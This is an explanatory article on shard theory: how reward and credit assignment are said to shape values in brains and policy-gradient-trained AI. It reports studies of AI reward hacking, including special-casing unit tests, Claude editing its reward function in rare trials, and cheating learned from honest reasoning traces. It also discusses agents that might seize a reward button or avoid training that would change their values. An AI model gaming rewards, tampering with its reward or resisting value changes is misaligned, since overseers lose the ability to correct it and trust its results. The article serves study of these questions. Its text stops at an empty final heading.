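# Reinforcement events in shard theory: how reward is said to form values

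## What is a reinforcement event?

In shard theory, a reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward (or penalty) triggers credit assignment and so changes which computations will run in similar situations later. Shard theory is the hypothesis that values, both in people and in AI systems that learn by trial and error, accumulate from a long history of such events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives an everyday example. Someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward center, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, including the decisions to meet the friend and tell the joke. Those thoughts then come more readily when the friend is around. After enough such occasions, the person can be said to value friendship.

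The theory comes from *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of essays by Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues, including Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The sequence began on 14 July 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, sister websites where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) came out on 25 July. David Udell, then in the research training program SERI MATS, published *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) on 11 August. It is not part of the sequence, but it defines its terms more explicitly. Pope and Turner's "The shard theory of human values", which applies the theory to the human brain, followed on 4 September.

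### Reward, policy and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning means learning from a signal of how good or bad things are, without being shown the right answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a loop. At time $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (such as a position in a maze or a picture on a screen) and takes an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. Reward here means the number, or in an animal the brain signal, that the learning process uses to update the learner. Sugar and pain trigger such signals innately, while money does so only because people have learned what it leads to.

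The agent's policy is its rule for turning a situation into probabilities over actions: go to the favorite restaurant nine times in ten, try somewhere else the tenth time. In present-day AI the policy is usually a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights"), and learning consists of changing the weights. Designers of these algorithms generally want the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards,

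$$E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. This sum is the designers' yardstick. Whether a trained agent takes it on as its own goal is a further question, and Turner's July essay argues that in general it does not.

Many algorithms, and apparently brains too, learn more from the difference between the reward they receive and the reward they expected than from the reward itself. In the simplest version, the learner keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward it expects, receives a reward $r$, computes the prediction error $\delta = r - V$, and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of that error to $V$. If it expects 6 and gets 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.4. If it expects 10 and gets 6, the error is negative, even though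 6 is still a reward. Dopamine release follows this error fairly closely, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes newer work finding that dopamine carries other information too.

Credit assignment is harder. A chess program finds out after sixty moves that it has won, and something has to settle which of the sixty deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky described this as the basic credit-assignment problem in 1961, and every learning algorithm contains some answer to it, good or bad. In shard theory the candidates for credit include thoughts as well as actions. Turner uses the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward, and credit assignment picks out thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" along with the motor routine for taking out a wallet. (In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's account of what reward strengthens,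 because the original wording did not hold for a common family of AI training methods.)

### From usage to a definition

Pope and Turner use "reinforcement event" in the September essay without defining it, but they use it fairly consistently. A reinforcement event happens when a reward circuit in someone's brain fires. It can be negative, as when embarrassment over a drunken text message triggers a penalty. These events also have lasting effects, since Pope and Turner explain what a shard is by referring to the events that produced it.

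Udell calls a reinforcement schedule "a pairing of world states and reinforcement events". Developers decide which states trigger an event, either by writing a simple rule that gives reinforcement or by having human overseers give it. In a person, according to Udell, hardwired circuits below the cortex determine which states trigger events.

So Udell uses "reinforcement event" to mean something close to giving the reward itself, whereas Pope and Turner also include what the reward does to the learner. The wider sense is more useful for a theory of how values form, and it is the one in the definition above. In this sense, showing an AI model a score of 10 out of 10 after its training has ended and its weights no longer change is not a reinforcement event. The model may well write something different in reply, but no learning process has used the score.

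### What the theory assumes about the brain

The September essay rests on three assumptions. One is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns largely from scratch. Genes may fix the broad layout of the brain, but the local wiring starts out more or less random and experience does the rest. This matters because it limits what evolution can build in. If the concept "juice" forms in a different place in every brain, the genome cannot attach a desire to it in advance. It can only attach a response to something simple, such as sugar on the tongue. (Critics who study heredity dispute how far this goes.)

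Shard theory also assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning. Without using reward, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and corrects itself. This produces a world model, a store of knowledge about what is where and what leads to what. Udell's practical reason for including this assumption is that reward alone is too sparse a signal to make a randomly wired learner capable of much in a complicated environment.

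Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning with hardwired reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. When one of these circuits fires, the thoughts and mental routines that led to the firing become more likely to run again in similar mental contexts. The context is mental because a brain circuit has no direct access to the outside world, and whether it fires depends on the signals it receives from other circuits.

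### The juice pouch

Pope and Turner then work through one example, which they present as speculation about mechanism. They suppose the genome builds in one reward circuit that fires when a hungry baby tastes sugar.

The baby gets hold of a pouch of apple juice, more or less by accident, and sips. Sugar reaches her tongue, the reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to move her arm toward a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. Juice behind her doesn't affect what she does, because nothing in her brain yet represents juice she cannot see.

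Meanwhile, she has been building a world model through prediction, and it can eventually represent that there is juice behind her. When she then happens to turn around, she sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to the mental context in which it happened, roughly "the juice is behind me". With repetition, this knowledge from her world model comes to guide her actions.

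Planning builds on what the baby's brain has already learned, including how to predict the results of her own movements. A computation of the form "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it" therefore requires little beyond that, and it leads to sugar often enough for reward to strengthen it. By this time, other reward circuits have built other tendencies, such as moving toward friendly adults, and a baby who kept turning back and forth between the adult and the juice would reach neither. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for how such conflicts are settled. The juice-related computations raise the probability of plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and perhaps lower the probability of other plans.

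These computations favor juice, not activation of the sugar circuit, even though that circuit supplied all the reward. This is because, Pope and Turner argue, credit assignment acts on the computations that took part in getting the juice, which were about pouches, turning and grabbing. "If this will fire my sugar circuit, do it" was not among them, so reward probably neither created nor strengthened it. What the baby has learned about juice would not favor a plan to stimulate the circuit with an electrode.

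The argument depends on what was going on in the baby's head. In the July essay, Turner grants that when a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that kind of thought. The baby is an easy case because she presumably doesn't know about reward circuits.

### Shards and subshards

A shard is a set of computations, built by similar past reinforcement events, that influence decisions in certain contexts. The juice shard is everything those sips of juice built: reaching, turning around, and small rules about which movements will bring a pouch into view. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as "if a pouch is in front of me, grab it". In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 (undated) describe shards as computations that steer behavior in both brains and artificial networks, and that become more likely to trigger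 again when they are reinforced.

Udell's version of the story, which replaces the juice with a lollipop, shows most clearly how small pieces join into larger ones. A baby has already learned to reach for bright red disks. One day she cries loudly for no particular reason, and the crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger the reaching. Reward then strengthens the crying and the reaching together. Udell thinks most things that deserve to be called shards are long chains of this kind.

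Adults can also anticipate reinforcement events and avoid them. Udell imagines a student with an offer from a top law school who dislikes an egotistical streak in herself. Big-firm law would pay for many things she wants, but she expects it would also reward her egotism repeatedly until it counted for more in her decisions. She turns the offer down while her other values still outweigh the egotism. On shard theory, her choice is ordinary prudence, because the events she is avoiding would change what she wants. A theory on which her values never change would have trouble explaining it.

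### Penalties

A negative event goes through the same steps with the opposite result. Turner's example, in a comment on *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023), is a hand on a hot stove. Heat triggers sensory neurons, which lead to a penalty. The penalty triggers credit assignment, which weakens the decisions and thoughts it identifies as responsible. Udell calls this "anti-reinforcement". Genes cannot have prepared anyone for embarrassing text messages, however, and Pope and Turner say they do not yet understand how the brain arrives at a penalty for one.

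### A crude rule for giving credit

This leaves open how the brain identifies which computations were responsible for a reward. Evolution had to build the first version of the procedure into circuits that contain no information about lollipops or juice, so that version is unlikely to be sophisticated. Udell guesses that the brain strengthens whatever computations ran during the last 30 seconds, except those already running just before that.

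A baby has just got a lollipop into her mouth. In the last 30 seconds, her brain detected a red disk, moved an arm, opened her mouth, kicked her left leg and kept processing the hum of a fan. The subtraction removes the hum because her brain was already processing it before the 30 seconds began. Detecting the disk, reaching and opening her mouth rightly get credit. The kick also gets credit, although it didn't help her get the lollipop, and Udell calls this "splash damage".

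Repetition corrects most of this. Reaching for red disks repeatedly leads to sugar, and each success strengthens it. Kicking is about as likely to come before a bump on the shin as before a sweet, so its gains don't accumulate, and it survives at most as something like a tic. But repetition only filters out computations that have no regular connection with reward. Anything the baby can represent that tends to accompany sugar and slightly raises her chances of getting it will gain some strength, such as the red color, the crinkle of the wrapper, or the kitchen where the sweets are. Udell therefore predicts that a simple learner ends up with many overlapping values, each a rough stand-in for what the reward circuit detects.

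The rule can also fail in the other direction, by giving no credit to the opening steps of a long plan. If the baby formed an intention to cross the room a minute before she reached the lollipop, and kept that intention the whole way, the subtraction would cancel it along with the hum of the fan. Udell offers the rule only as something a primitive circuit could plausibly carry out, and Pope and Turner likewise suspect that the brain starts with a crude method and that people later learn better ones.

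### Reinforcement in behavioral psychology

The word "reinforcement" predates shard theory. It entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, and it became central to behaviorism, the movement to make psychology a science of behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the standard example of a hungry rat that presses a lever while a light is on and receives food. The rat becomes more likely to press the lever when it is hungry and the light is on again. Food counts as a reinforcer, in the original sense, only if presenting it makes the response more frequent. Reinforcement therefore strengthens the lever-pressing itself. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist, wanted to explain such changes without appealing to anything going on inside the animal.

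*An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* suggests that much of shard theory reinvents behaviorism, but for artificial agents, of which behaviorism is true. Turner disagreed in the comments, quoting some earlier notes and acknowledging that they were written after a few minutes of reading about behaviorism. Suppose someone touches a hot stove while believing they are getting on a bicycle. If reinforcement acted on outward behavior, the burn would make them wary of stoves. Turner expects it to make them wary of bicycles, because credit assignment can work only with what is in the brain at the time.

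Another commenter replied that not all behaviorists ignore the animal's mind. *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a handbook by a trainer who works in the behaviorist tradition, describes a mare being trained to prick up her ears on command. She had evidently grasped that her ears had something to do with getting grain, so she tried different positions, such as one forward and one back, until both went forward. Skinner's own "radical" behaviorism also counts thinking as a kind of behavior, which Turner acknowledges is closer to shard theory. Shard theory disagrees most with behaviorists who left thoughts out altogether, but even then the two accounts usually make the same predictions, because people who touch stoves generally know that they are doing so. An experimenter would need a case in which the learner's body does one thing while its brain represents another to tell the two accounts apart. Turner's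 bicycle example is such a case, but so far it is only a thought experiment.

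## What does reward strengthen when a network is trained?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), Turner wrote that reward "reinforces those computations which produced it." On 15 November he added a note that this is "not true in general" of policy gradients, the training methods the essay is mostly about. In the revised version, developers use reward to "upweight certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations", and this forms habits of thought in the network.

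The edit also weakened the argument. Turner had claimed that agents which don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because there would be no reward-oriented computations for credit assignment to reinforce. He replaced that sentence with a weaker one. Credit assignment could connect a mere prediction of reward to a motor routine and so create a new motive, but Turner thinks the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer is for the agent to already be making decisions for the sake of reward. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he called his old focus "imprecise/wrong", though probably often about right. The essay still contains some of the old language.

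One commenter, who basically agreed with Turner, doubted that any such claim could cover all of reinforcement learning, which is more a way of stating a problem than a technique. Another commenter pointed out that designers can use reward to adjust either the whole network that chooses actions or only a component that predicts reward, which the agent then consults when it plans. In the second design, reward improves the component's predictions, and the agent behaves much more like a maximizer. In September 2023 Turner limited the essay to "model-free" policy gradients, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. He still holds that reward works by making local changes to the agent under any algorithm that uses it to compute such changes. That is hard to dispute, but what the changes strengthen depends on the algorithm.

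### The policy-gradient rule

Policy gradients are the methods that made reinforcement learning popular for language models. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, a scorer returns a number, and the algorithm adjusts the weights. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces the adjustment to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

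Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that action more likely. $\Psi$ is a number for how well things went. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

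Reward affects the update only through the multiplier $\Psi$. Each weight changes in proportion to how much a small change in it would have altered the probability of the action taken, so a weight with no influence on that probability does not change. The rule has no step that identifies which thought deserves the credit.

REINFORCE, the classic version, has the update

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha (r - b) e$$

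where $\alpha$ is the step size (the learning rate), $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and $e$ is the same direction as before. The difference $r - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the baseline expected.

### Rewards that change nothing

If the reward equals the baseline, $r - b$ is zero and the weights don't change. If a model always gets 1 point and gets 1 point again, it has received a reward, but no reinforcement event has taken place.

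In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage (score minus baseline) of +2/3, and each failure has an advantage of −2/3. If all four score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the reward depended only on the outcome, and 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The model's true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the noise. A separate 150-step run from the same starting point, with an exact reward for the process, raised the score to 0.871.

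RLOO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless aside in a successful solution gains as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Udell expects the same "splash damage" when a baby happens to kick before getting a lollipop. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each token, so it can credit some tokens more than others. It also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

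### Three motives for putting away trash

Suppose an AI system gets 1 point for putting away trash and 0 otherwise. One of three hidden motives drives each attempt. The system cares about the trash with probability 0.3, cares about the reward with probability 0.1, and idles with probability 0.6. Under either of the first two motives, it always puts the trash away. The system stores a number called a logit for each motive and converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum.

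Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it goes on to learn, worked out the average update for this kind of policy in July 2026. The expected change in a logit is proportional to the option's probability times its advantage. The average reward here is 0.4, so one step at a learning rate of 1 gives:

| Motive | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected logit change | New probability |
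|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the trash | 0.30 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Cares about the reward | 0.10 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| Idles | 0.60 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

The two successful motives earn the same reward, but the ratio between them rises from 3.0 to about 3.4 because the more common motive produces more of the successes. If training continues in very small steps, the reward motive rises to about 12% and then declines. When idling has fallen to 1%, caring about the trash is at 95% and caring about the reward is at 4%. This outcome depends on the motives' starting probabilities, not their content, so swapping those probabilities would make the reward motive dominant.

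Those are averages over many attempts. In a single successful attempt, the training algorithm has access to the action but not the motive behind it. Success had a probability of 0.4, with 0.3 from the trash motive and 0.1 from the reward motive, and the gradient divides the credit in those proportions. The logits change by +0.27 for the trash motive, +0.09 for the reward motive and −0.36 for idling, even if the system was acting purely for the reward in that attempt.

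Turner's first wording fails here. The trash motive contributed nothing to that success, yet reward strengthened it because it would have made the same action likely. If the system wrote down its motive before acting, the written motive would be part of the output that the rule credits. A success after writing down the reward motive would instead raise that motive's logit by 0.54 and lower the trash motive's by 0.18.

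Given the same text, a real network normally runs the same computation. Many parts of that computation contribute to the token probabilities at once, and chance enters when the network picks a token. Geodesic suggests that a model's motives might likewise all be active together, in varying strengths, with no single reason behind an action. Turner's first wording fits this case better, because the gradient passes through computations that actually ran.

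The example also makes single reinforcement events look a little arbitrary, because whether a particular failure is one can depend on the designers' choice of baseline. With a baseline of 0.4, a failed attempt changes the logits by +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. With no baseline, a failure doesn't change them and each success changes them more (+0.45, +0.15 and −0.60). The average change over many attempts is the same either way, and Lambert explains that this holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Designers use a baseline for convenience, because it makes learning less noisy.

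### Actions the agent never tried

In the comments on Turner's essay, Wei Dai and Pope disagreed about whether reward can strengthen something that hasn't happened yet. Wei Dai imagined an agent that sees its own reward as an input and considers whether increasing it would be good. Even if the agent decides against it, Wei Dai suggested, training would push it slightly toward "yes", because "yes" would earn more reward. Pope replied that the algorithm can't do this, because no gradient points toward "yes" if the agent never tries it.

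Matthew "Vaniver" Gray objected that if some weight already controls how strongly the network pursues reward, the gradient will surely increase it. Turner doubted that a freshly initialized network contains such a weight. He also expected that simpler habits, learned earlier, would already be producing the reward, so a new motive to pursue it would add little.

Pope is right on the narrow point, because only actions the agent has taken enter the formula. But actions share weights, so strengthening one can change the probability of another that the agent has never tried, as Oliver Sourbut pointed out in the same thread. In Turner's example, someone who already runs from wolves is frightened by a bear, and that one update may be enough to make them run from large furry animals in general. Turner expects updates to follow concepts the learner already has, which makes the starting state of the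 network very important.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which anyone can see what reward has selected. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions that differed only in the label at the top, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They wrote example answers for two characters, Alice and Bob, who both begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse.

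The researchers first trained the model to imitate 1,500 of these answers, half of them Alice's and half Bob's. It then answered as each character about half the time. Next, they applied reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding the model for correct answers but not for the name it used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were the same. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and the accuracy results were reversed.

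(The accuracy on A should have roughly doubled, as the share of Alice answers did. The researchers traced the shortfall to testing at "temperature zero", where the model always gives its most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

Rewarding correct answers strengthened "I am Alice" and the policy of refusing B questions, even though refusing had never been rewarded. This fits Turner's revised wording well. The model answered as Alice more often, so Alice's other behaviors became more frequent too. Three other models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, gave similar results, so the effect is probably not a quirk of one small network. The pattern also held when the two policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, instead of in a name.

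But the researchers had installed Alice and Bob as two separate packages, and reward only had to strengthen one over the other. They don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces such packages, or how strongly a real model's good behavior in one setting is linked to bad behavior in another.

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a general version of the trash example. It covers a fixed set of policies whose shares follow the softmax rule and are trained by continuous gradient ascent. Policies that earn less than the maximum fade out. Among those tied for the maximum, the ratio of a more common policy's share to a rarer one's always increases. They call this second result amplification. The Alice and Bob case doesn't test it, because Bob earns nothing on A questions and was bound to lose.

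### Motives that look alike in training

Amplification matters most when two motives produce the same behavior throughout training but different behavior afterwards. Geodesic modeled this with three patterns of thought: an ineffective one that usually fails the task, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that matches the aligned one in training but not outside it. The simulated runs began with the same low success rate and differed only in the initial ratio of aligned to misaligned patterns. The runs were indistinguishable during training, but only the run that had started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside it.

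A developer watching the reward go up therefore couldn't tell these runs apart. Chance can also decide the outcome. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of attempts, runs that began with two equally good and equally likely options often ended up strongly favoring whichever came up more in the first few steps. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the spread in outcomes.

The starting point matters less when the rewards differ. In another of the models, an honest approach to a task earns 0.8 on average, because the system can solve only 80% of the problems, and a cheat that always works earns 1. If the cheat is rare enough at the start, the system learns the honest approach first, but with enough further training it switches to the cheat. On this model, a good starting point can preserve a motive indefinitely when the alternative earns the same reward, but only for a while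 when the alternative earns more.

Geodesic presents this work as an aid to intuition and says it is not a proof about language models. The models have three options and a single task, and their exact behavior depends on the softmax. They also aren't independent support for the theorem, since Lennie Wells worked on both projects. But they do show that models can receive identical rewards and behave identically in training yet have very different motives, at least under one standard learning rule.

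### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

The experiment most relevant to whether reasons matter used no reinforcement learning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass all the tests was to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. When given an extra instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model cheated 28% of the time.

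The researchers discarded the cheating answers and kept 146 honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them. They checked many by hand. Then they removed the instruction that encouraged cheating and trained the model to reproduce the honest solutions. This training matches the policy-gradient rule with $\Psi = 1$ for every example, except that the model had written the text in response to a different prompt.

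On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, cheating went down, as one would expect from training on honest answers. The reasoning that accompanied those answers probably caused the increase. In half of the 146 reasoning traces the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. When the instruction was removed, the model was learning to think about the tests unprompted.

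Another possible explanation is "subliminal" learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, through patterns no reader would notice. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. Every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect. The study covers one programming task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and the researchers don't think the same mechanism explains why commercial models cheat.

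Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, called the result a win for the view that "reward reinforces previous computations", which is close to the wording he had withdrawn in 2022. He said that before his essay, people mostly treated reinforcement learning as a sieve or a carrot and stick, and few had guessed that what a model learns depends on why it acted. He gave himself and Pope "a bunch of points" but acknowledged that his prediction had been less precise than the result.

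Others in the discussion thought Turner was claiming too much. Oliver Daniels pointed out that researchers had worried about models that get high reward for the wrong reasons since well before 2022. Someone answered that this experiment raises a different worry, because the thoughts about cheating contributed nothing to the honest answers and the model picked them up as a reflex. Another participant thought the result follows from how policy gradients work, and that the good parts of shard theory mostly explain policy gradients to people in AI safety, who needed the explanation. That division of credit seems about right. The formula was old, and another commenter said the general setup, in which perfectly labeled training data still leads to bad behavior, was old too. But Turner's way of thinking about the formula did help produce this experiment.

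The result supports less than Turner's phrase suggests. One commenter separated two claims. The first is that training on a correct answer also strengthens the written reasoning that came before it. This is close to certain, because that reasoning is part of the output, like "I am Alice". The second is that training strengthens the computation inside the network that produced the answer. The gradient strengthens whatever would most easily make the same tokens more likely, which could be a different computation. Azarbal and colleagues tested the first claim. They agreed with readers that the next step should be to train on the honest answers with the reasoning removed, which would show how much of the effect comes from the written reasoning. Testing the second claim would require identifying the computation inside the network before and after the update.

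## Does it follow that trained agents will not seek reward?

Even if reward only adjusts a network's weights, those adjustments could produce an agent that wants reward. Turner therefore needs a further argument to get from how reward acts on a network to what the network ends up pursuing. In December 2025 he distinguished three claims in his 2022 essay: that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, that reward functions as developers use them in practice do not represent goals, and that systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize their reward signal.

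The definitional claim is aimed at textbooks, which describe reinforcement learning as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal". This phrase describes the designers' aim, which may not be the policy's. Turner himself confused the two while writing his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

Developers sometimes reward things they don't value for their own sake. In "reward shaping", for example, they might give a robot points for each step toward the trash can, because a robot that scores only at the end learns too slowly. So a reward of 1 for putting away trash need not measure how good it is to have the trash put away, though many practitioners read it that way.

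Both of these claims are well supported, but neither implies the claim about trained systems, which is a forecast about what Turner calls reward optimizers. A reward optimizer reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, such an agent would give up the pizza and keep the reward.

### Pizza, trash and drugs

Turner's case for the forecast starts from the pizza outing. Even a diner who is thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be is mostly thinking about friends, shops and slices, so reward mostly strengthens those thoughts. But in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says he thinks most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but the choice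 is close to his own test for a reward optimizer, and he expects most people to choose as a reward optimizer would.

His main example for AI is a robot whose trainer presses a button to give reward whenever it puts away trash. The robot eventually works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Its decisions come from computations that past rewards built around trash. If it pressed the button, reward would strengthen button-pressing, and before long it would stop putting trash away. Judged by what it now cares about, that is a bad plan, so it leaves the button alone. (Pope remarked that it might well seize the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. That would be a serious problem for the trainer, but of a different kind.)

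Udell describes two people who reason the same way. A law student turns down a lucrative career because it would feed her egotism, and another person refuses heroin because they expect it to crowd out everything else they care about. All of these agents already have values to protect and can foresee what the reward would do to them. A robot that bumps into the button before learning what it does has neither the values nor the foresight, so the reward would strengthen the bumping. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the consequences of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

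Some theorems appear to rule all this out, because they guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry using the values of neighboring states. Suppose staying home gives a reward of 10 per step forever, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Taking drugs that are ten steps away gives a reward of 1,000 once, which is worth about 349 from home. After enough updates, the estimate for the agent's present location reflects the drugs' higher value, and the agent goes to get them.

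Turner replies that people are not forced into addiction this way because they never fill in the table, which would require trying every action. An agent that learned like that would soon kill itself. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even a little". His reply removes a proof that agents must end up seeking reward, but it doesn't show that they won't.

The analogy with evolution has a similarly limited use. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to maximize that number. So selecting for X does not imply getting something that pursues X. Turner argues more directly that if an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally hard for getting reward,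 reaching the goal and reaching red things. This selection therefore gives no special reason to expect the agent to care about reward rather than the other two.

### The objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thought gradient descent would tend to favor reward-seeking over time. He argued that once a system understands the world well, "choose actions that I expect to lead to reward" will tend to get more reward than "try to complete the task". He also thought the human analogy was weak evidence, since human brains do much besides search for policies that get high reward.

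Turner replied that training is too complicated to assume it ends at the policy with the most reward. Another participant pointed to incomplete exploration. Christiano doubted that this would lead an agent to want the task instead of the reward unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. He called that an extremely strong condition. The participant replied that reward and task completion need only coincide in the first few examples. The agent might then come to want either one, or both. If it comes to want the task, and is smart enough by the time the two diverge, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

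The disagreement is mostly about what happens when the grader makes mistakes. If it makes none, pursuing reward and pursuing the task earn the same reward, and the more common motive can remain more common, as in Geodesic's simulations. But real graders do make mistakes, and pursuing reward can then earn more. Christiano's argument seems stronger for agents that can't influence their own training. The participant's reply applies only if the agent can influence its training and acquired decent values first.

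Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective used in training from the objective a trained model pursues in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). One co-author said that paper already contained the basic point of Turner's essay, and added in a later reply that its account of deceptive models makes sense only if training reinforces computations that already exist. Turner thought few people had absorbed the idea, and that some who called it obvious had not. He also claimed to go further than the paper by denying that reward encodes a goal at all and by predicting that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal. The paper did make the definitional claim first, but the prediction is more clearly Turner's own, and it is also the part most open to testing against evidence.

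Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that the argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms. Turner conceded much of this in a September 2023 note that limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. But people plan with models of the world and can predict that an action will be rewarding before they have tried it, so his examples of the pizza eater, the law student and the person refusing heroin all fall outside the class of learners that the essay now covers. One commenter would have written the essay about planning agents, a class that includes people, and softened "won't" to "won't necessarily". The human cases seem to support only this weaker claim. Language models are closer to the essay's restricted scope because developers often train them with policy gradients, but the models can also plan in writing before they act.

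### Turner's defense in 2025

By 2025 language models were often exploiting flaws in their tasks, for instance by hardcoding the answers to unit tests, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his forecast. He thinks the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking", which covers both specification gaming, where the model finds an unintended way to score well, and reward optimization, where the score itself is the model's goal and it might overwrite the function that computes it. Turner had forecast only that reward optimization would not happen, and nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

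He also cited "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually toward editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That result fits his forecast, but a model could care about reward and still not edit the function, for example because it expected to get caught. Turner acknowledged that tampering is only one form of reward optimization and that nobody had a reliable test for the others. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely, copying how AI systems talk in its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

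The essay needed one substantial correction. In 2022 Turner reasoned that a motive must form early in training to become dominant, and that early on an agent doesn't know what reward is. That reasoning fits a baby or a robot, but a language model has read about reward and reward-seeking AI before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen those thoughts from the start. The model may also have learned a stereotype that smart AI systems seek reward, and may act it out. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

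He published criteria for what would prove him wrong. Someone must demonstrate a system that, given a clear choice between completing a task and getting a higher reward signal without completing it, chooses the higher reward signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behavior must come from standard reinforcement learning, with no instructions to behave this way and no demonstrations of it. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A second forecast covers whether this would happen without help from the stereotype, for example in a model that had never read about AI.

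### Changing what a model believes about its grader

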